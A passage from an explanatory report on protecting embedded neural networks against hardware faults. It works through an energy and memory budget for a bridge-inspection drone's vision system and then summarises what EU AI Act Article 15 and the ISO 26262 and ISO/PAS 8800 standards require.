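Correction can also keep the wrong value. When two copies differed but both were within the normal range, this system kept the smaller one, because large errors usually do more damage. If the correct value is 3 and a bit flip changes one copy to almost zero, the system keeps the corrupted copy.

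### An inspection drone on a fixed budget

A drone that photographs bridges to find cracks might fly at 2 m/s about five metres from the structure. A neural network labels each pixel as steel, cable, tree or sky, and the route planner uses the labels to keep the drone at a safe distance.

The vision computer resembles the board that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues measured. It draws 6.6 watts, processes about 23 images a second and runs a network with 320 kilobytes of 8-bit weights. The other numbers in this example are assumptions. The drone draws 150 watts in flight and has a 25-minute battery, which holds 225,000 joules.

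The designer reserves 6% of the battery for the fallback, enough for 90 seconds of flight to a landing place. All other protections together may use 1% of the battery, or 1.5 watts on average, and 64 kilobytes of the vision computer's memory. Memory limits them more than energy does, since a second copy of the weights would need 320 kilobytes.

| Protection | Power | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks for frozen, dark or overexposed images | 0.05 W | 8 KB |
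| Two extra copies of 4,000 biases and scales, with a vote | 0.02 W | 32 KB |
| Checksums for blocks of weights, checked every second | 0.03 W | 2 KB |
| Checks on the arithmetic in each layer | 0.86 W | 12 KB |
| Separate flight controller with a distance sensor | 0.40 W | Its own |
| Total | 1.36 W | 54 KB |

The weights never change in flight, so the drone can reload a damaged block from permanent storage and needs only a checksum to find it. An error may last up to a second, during which the drone moves two metres. The biases and scales get stronger protection because one flipped bit in them can do far more damage, and they are few enough to copy. Training with injected faults makes the network more tolerant of flipped bits in the weights and adds no power use in flight.

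The estimate for the arithmetic checks assumes 13% more work, the upper end of what Sharif and colleagues measured on a simulated microcontroller. The drone would then process about 20 images a second, which is enough at this speed.

The designer keeps ReLU for its accuracy and skips adversarial training because few people have a reason to fool a bridge-inspection drone and the distance sensor doesn't depend on the images. The separate flight controller can stop, back away and land without the vision computer. This separation uses 0.4 watts, which is little for a 150-watt drone but too much for a sensor that has to run for years on a coin cell.

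Suppose that of every 100 dangerous errors, 20 come from the vision computer's hardware, 30 from the camera or bad light, and 50 from mistakes the network learned. The hardware checks catch 95% of the first group, and the input checks catch 80% of the second. Neither catches the learned mistakes. The distance sensor then catches 80% of the remaining errors, and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time.

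| Design | Errors detected | Errors that still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| All protections | 88.6 | 15.8 |
| No hardware checks | 84.8 | 19.4 |
| No distance sensor | 43.0 | 59.2 |

The hardware checks use two-thirds of the power and prevent fewer than four harmful outcomes. The distance sensor prevents 43, even assuming the fallback would work equally well without it. Raising the fallback's success rate from 95% to 99% would prevent about as many harmful outcomes as all the hardware checks do. If the budget shrank, the designer should drop the arithmetic checks first, unless the drone had to work somewhere with much more radiation.

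The result depends heavily on how independent the distance sensor's errors are from the model's. If most learned mistakes involve thin cables, which the sensor also tends to miss, the sensor might catch only 40% of those mistakes. About 35 errors would then cause harm instead of 16.

The drone also needs a mild response to alarms, because bad inputs are rare and most alarms will be false. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) recommends judging a monitor by how much it reduces the system's ability to do its job, as well as by the hazards it prevents. At 20 images a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 means 30 false alarms per flight. If every false alarm ended the flight, the drone would never finish an inspection. If the drone hovers for two seconds and lands only when the alarm persists, false alarms take up one minute of a 25-minute flight, which is still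 four times the energy budget for all the checks.

### What the law and the standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers "may" achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so none of these is compulsory. Recital 75, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a way to interrupt operation safely when something is abnormal or the system leaves its intended conditions. Merely stopping a drone's motors while it is over a road wouldn't meet that description.

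Article 15 also requires resilience against attackers and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article sets no limit on failures, no minimum detection rate and no rule for what to do when attack resistance and fault tolerance conflict.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that these duties cover only high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish more detailed guidance on how to comply.

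The car industry's standards are more specific about hardware. ISO 26262 limits the rate of random hardware failures, and its Part 9 (ISO, 2018) covers failures with shared causes and when more and less critical parts may coexist in one system. But Part 9 excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken, so it doesn't cover a detector that misses a wheelchair while its hardware is working perfectly.

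ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, fills part of this gap. It addresses inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and has sections on applying ISO 26262 to AI, choosing an architecture, monitoring cars in use and reapproving a network after retraining. It does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, so the designer still has to choose the number format, the layers to protect and the faults to inject in tests, and justify those choices to an assessor.
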